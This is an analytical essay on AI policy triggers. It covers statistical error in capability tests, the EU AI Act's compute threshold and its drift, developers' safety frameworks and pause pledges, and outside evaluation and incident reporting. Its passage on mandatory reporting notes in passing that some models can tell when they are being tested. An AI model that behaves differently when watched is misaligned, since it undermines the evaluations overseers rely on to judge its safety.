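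Such a trigger can still give the wrong result by chance. A model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run would succeed at least 10 times out of 20 in about a quarter of tests. One that succeeds 60% of the time would fall short in about 13%. With 100 attempts and the same 50% standard, the 40% model would set off the trigger only about 3% of the time. A ministry that fears a missed danger more than a false alarm should set the standard below the success rate that worries it most.

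The trigger also has to come early enough. If a measured ability doubles every d months and the government needs L months to act, it should set the trigger at

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/d)

If an ability doubles every six months and the government needs 18 months to prepare, the trigger should be an eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then shortens to four months, the ability will reach the dangerous level 12 months after the trigger, six months before the government is ready.

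Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different policies. Security measures should respond to what a system can do in tests, before its release. Help for workers can respond to observed changes in jobs and wages, although governments need years to prepare retraining and unemployment insurance. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

A government doesn't always need to know why workers lost their jobs before it starts helping them. Income support helps unemployed young programmers whether they lost their jobs because of AI or high interest rates. But a tax on AI to compensate them would be hard to justify without establishing that AI caused their job losses.

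Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would start a response automatically. They observe that policy did not change dramatically when AI systems passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. So they prefer triggers that start a reassessment. But governments had mostly not tied any action to those exams, so their inaction doesn't show that triggers with actions attached would fail. A trigger that only starts a reassessment also lets officials keep reassessing indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is for the action to take effect automatically unless a named official publishes reasons for suspending it.

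### The EU's computing threshold

Triggers can also change in meaning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the compute threshold is the most concrete of several ways to identify such models.

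The same number of operations produces a more capable model as training methods improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for this. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued from December 2023, when negotiators agreed the Act, to October 2026, the computing power needed would have fallen by a factor of 2^(34/8), or about 19. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations in October 2026 would then match one that needed 1.9 × 10²⁶ in December 2023. Ho and colleagues' range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time gives a factor from about 5 to 110.

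Developers are also using more computing power. In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had been officially reported as above the threshold, though a few others were estimated to exceed it. By April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ operations and two were above 10²⁶.

Whether the threshold is now too low or too high depends on its purpose. If regulators want to watch only the few most advanced models, it covers too many, and they should raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. But if they want to watch every model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023, the threshold is too high. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about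 5 × 10²³. Raising the threshold would exempt even more of these models.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing-power threshold without a new law, but the Act sets no formula for doing so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this flexibility as an advantage because AI changes so fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the computing power developers report. Developers might also avoid a threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or by splitting the work across jurisdictions.

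Bommasani and colleagues compare computing power with other possible thresholds.

| Threshold based on | Example | When it is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Small companies can build very capable models |
| Training cost | 10²⁵ operations | Before training | Better methods change what the cost buys |
| Test results | Skill at finding software faults | After training | People disagree about which tests to trust |
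| Use | Number of business users | After release | Developers of downloadable models may not know it |

They conclude that regulators should use computing power, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter to find models that need closer examination. This seems right. Tests for dangerous abilities measure what regulators care about more directly, but their results come too late for any rule about how to train the model. Flagging too many models also does less harm when the next step is a test rather than a ban.

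### Developers' own thresholds

Bengio and colleagues count 12 AI companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several of these frameworks contain "if-then commitments", under which the company adds protections as its models become more capable.

OpenAI's framework distinguishes "High" from "Critical" abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In each case it did so as a precaution, without conclusive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic similarly added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

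These decisions put the burden of proof on those claiming a model is safe, which makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. But they also make the classifications less informative. Suppose a company would classify 99% of dangerous models as High, and also 60% of harmless ones because its tests can't rule out danger. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.65, so a High classification would raise an outsider's probability of danger from 20% to 29%. The safeguards may be justified, but journalists shouldn't report the classification as a discovery that the model is dangerous.

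In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, Reuters reported. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations ahead of a wider release. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

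OpenAI's commitment seems to have affected its conduct, and the restrictions probably cost it some business. But OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether its safeguards were good enough for release. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release. Outsiders know that OpenAI restricted Astra, but not whether a judge without a commercial interest would have released it on the same terms.

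In February 2026, Anthropic changed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* report that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But if two companies are level and each will pause only when it is ahead, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to stop together. To stop together, they would need an agreement or a law that binds them both.

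The change also gives forecasters a reason to be cautious about relying on voluntary pledges. If a forecaster thinks a company has a 70% chance of keeping its pledge unchanged until the trigger occurs, and an 80% chance of then obeying it if it does, she should put the chance of a pause under the pledge at only 56%. A company can also go further than its written policy requires, so how its staff act under pressure is better evidence of what it will do than the text alone.

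### Independent evaluation, disclosure and scheduled revision

Sarma and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators secure pre-release access to models and steady funding instead of one-off grants. Bommasani and colleagues also favour outside evaluation and want legal protection for the researchers who do it. These proposals would help with decisions like the one on Astra, where the developer judged its own safeguards. They would help less if evaluators needed each company's permission, because an evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to soften criticism. A legal right of access would therefore be better.

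Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. Bommasani and colleagues propose to supplement tests with adverse event reporting, in which developers must report certain harms after release and users can report them voluntarily. Regulators in medicine and aviation already use such systems to learn about problems nobody predicted. The California proposal would begin with a short, well-defined list of harms so that trivial reports don't bury the important ones. Agencies would extend the list as they learned more. A short list makes reports easier to compare, but it could exclude the unexpected harms the system is meant to find. Voluntary reports should therefore have an "other" category from the start.

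Underreporting also makes trends in incidents hard to measure. If people report 10% of incidents, 20 reports imply 200 incidents. A rise to 40 reports could mean that incidents have doubled, or that publicity has raised the reporting rate to 20% while the number of incidents has stayed the same. Occasional audits of a random sample of users would help regulators tell which has happened.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This part of their proposal seems mistaken, because reporting is most valuable for harms that tests miss, and some models can tell when they are being tested. A developer with good test results might deserve a simpler form, but it should still have to report serious harm.

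*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by leading developers. Researchers would benefit from the data, but that doesn't make the recommendation unreasonable. Disclosure rules also need someone other than the companies to decide who must comply. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few complied.

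They also recommend that governments be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its value. A fixed review schedule would make these changes harder to put off. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a threshold tied to that ability drifts by a factor of 8 between reviews two years apart, or 2.8 between annual reviews. An automatic formula could adjust the threshold between reviews, but it might adjust by the wrong amount, since a halving time of 5 months implies a 28-fold drift over two years and one of 14 months implies a 3.3-fold drift. Reviewers should also ask whether the threshold still serves its purpose, because a formula cannot determine whether the aim is to watch the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of ability.

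Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within the next few years, many of these preparations will not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start immediately with actions they can carry out quickly. A registration rule could take effect within months, while a new evaluation institute may need years to hire and train its staff.
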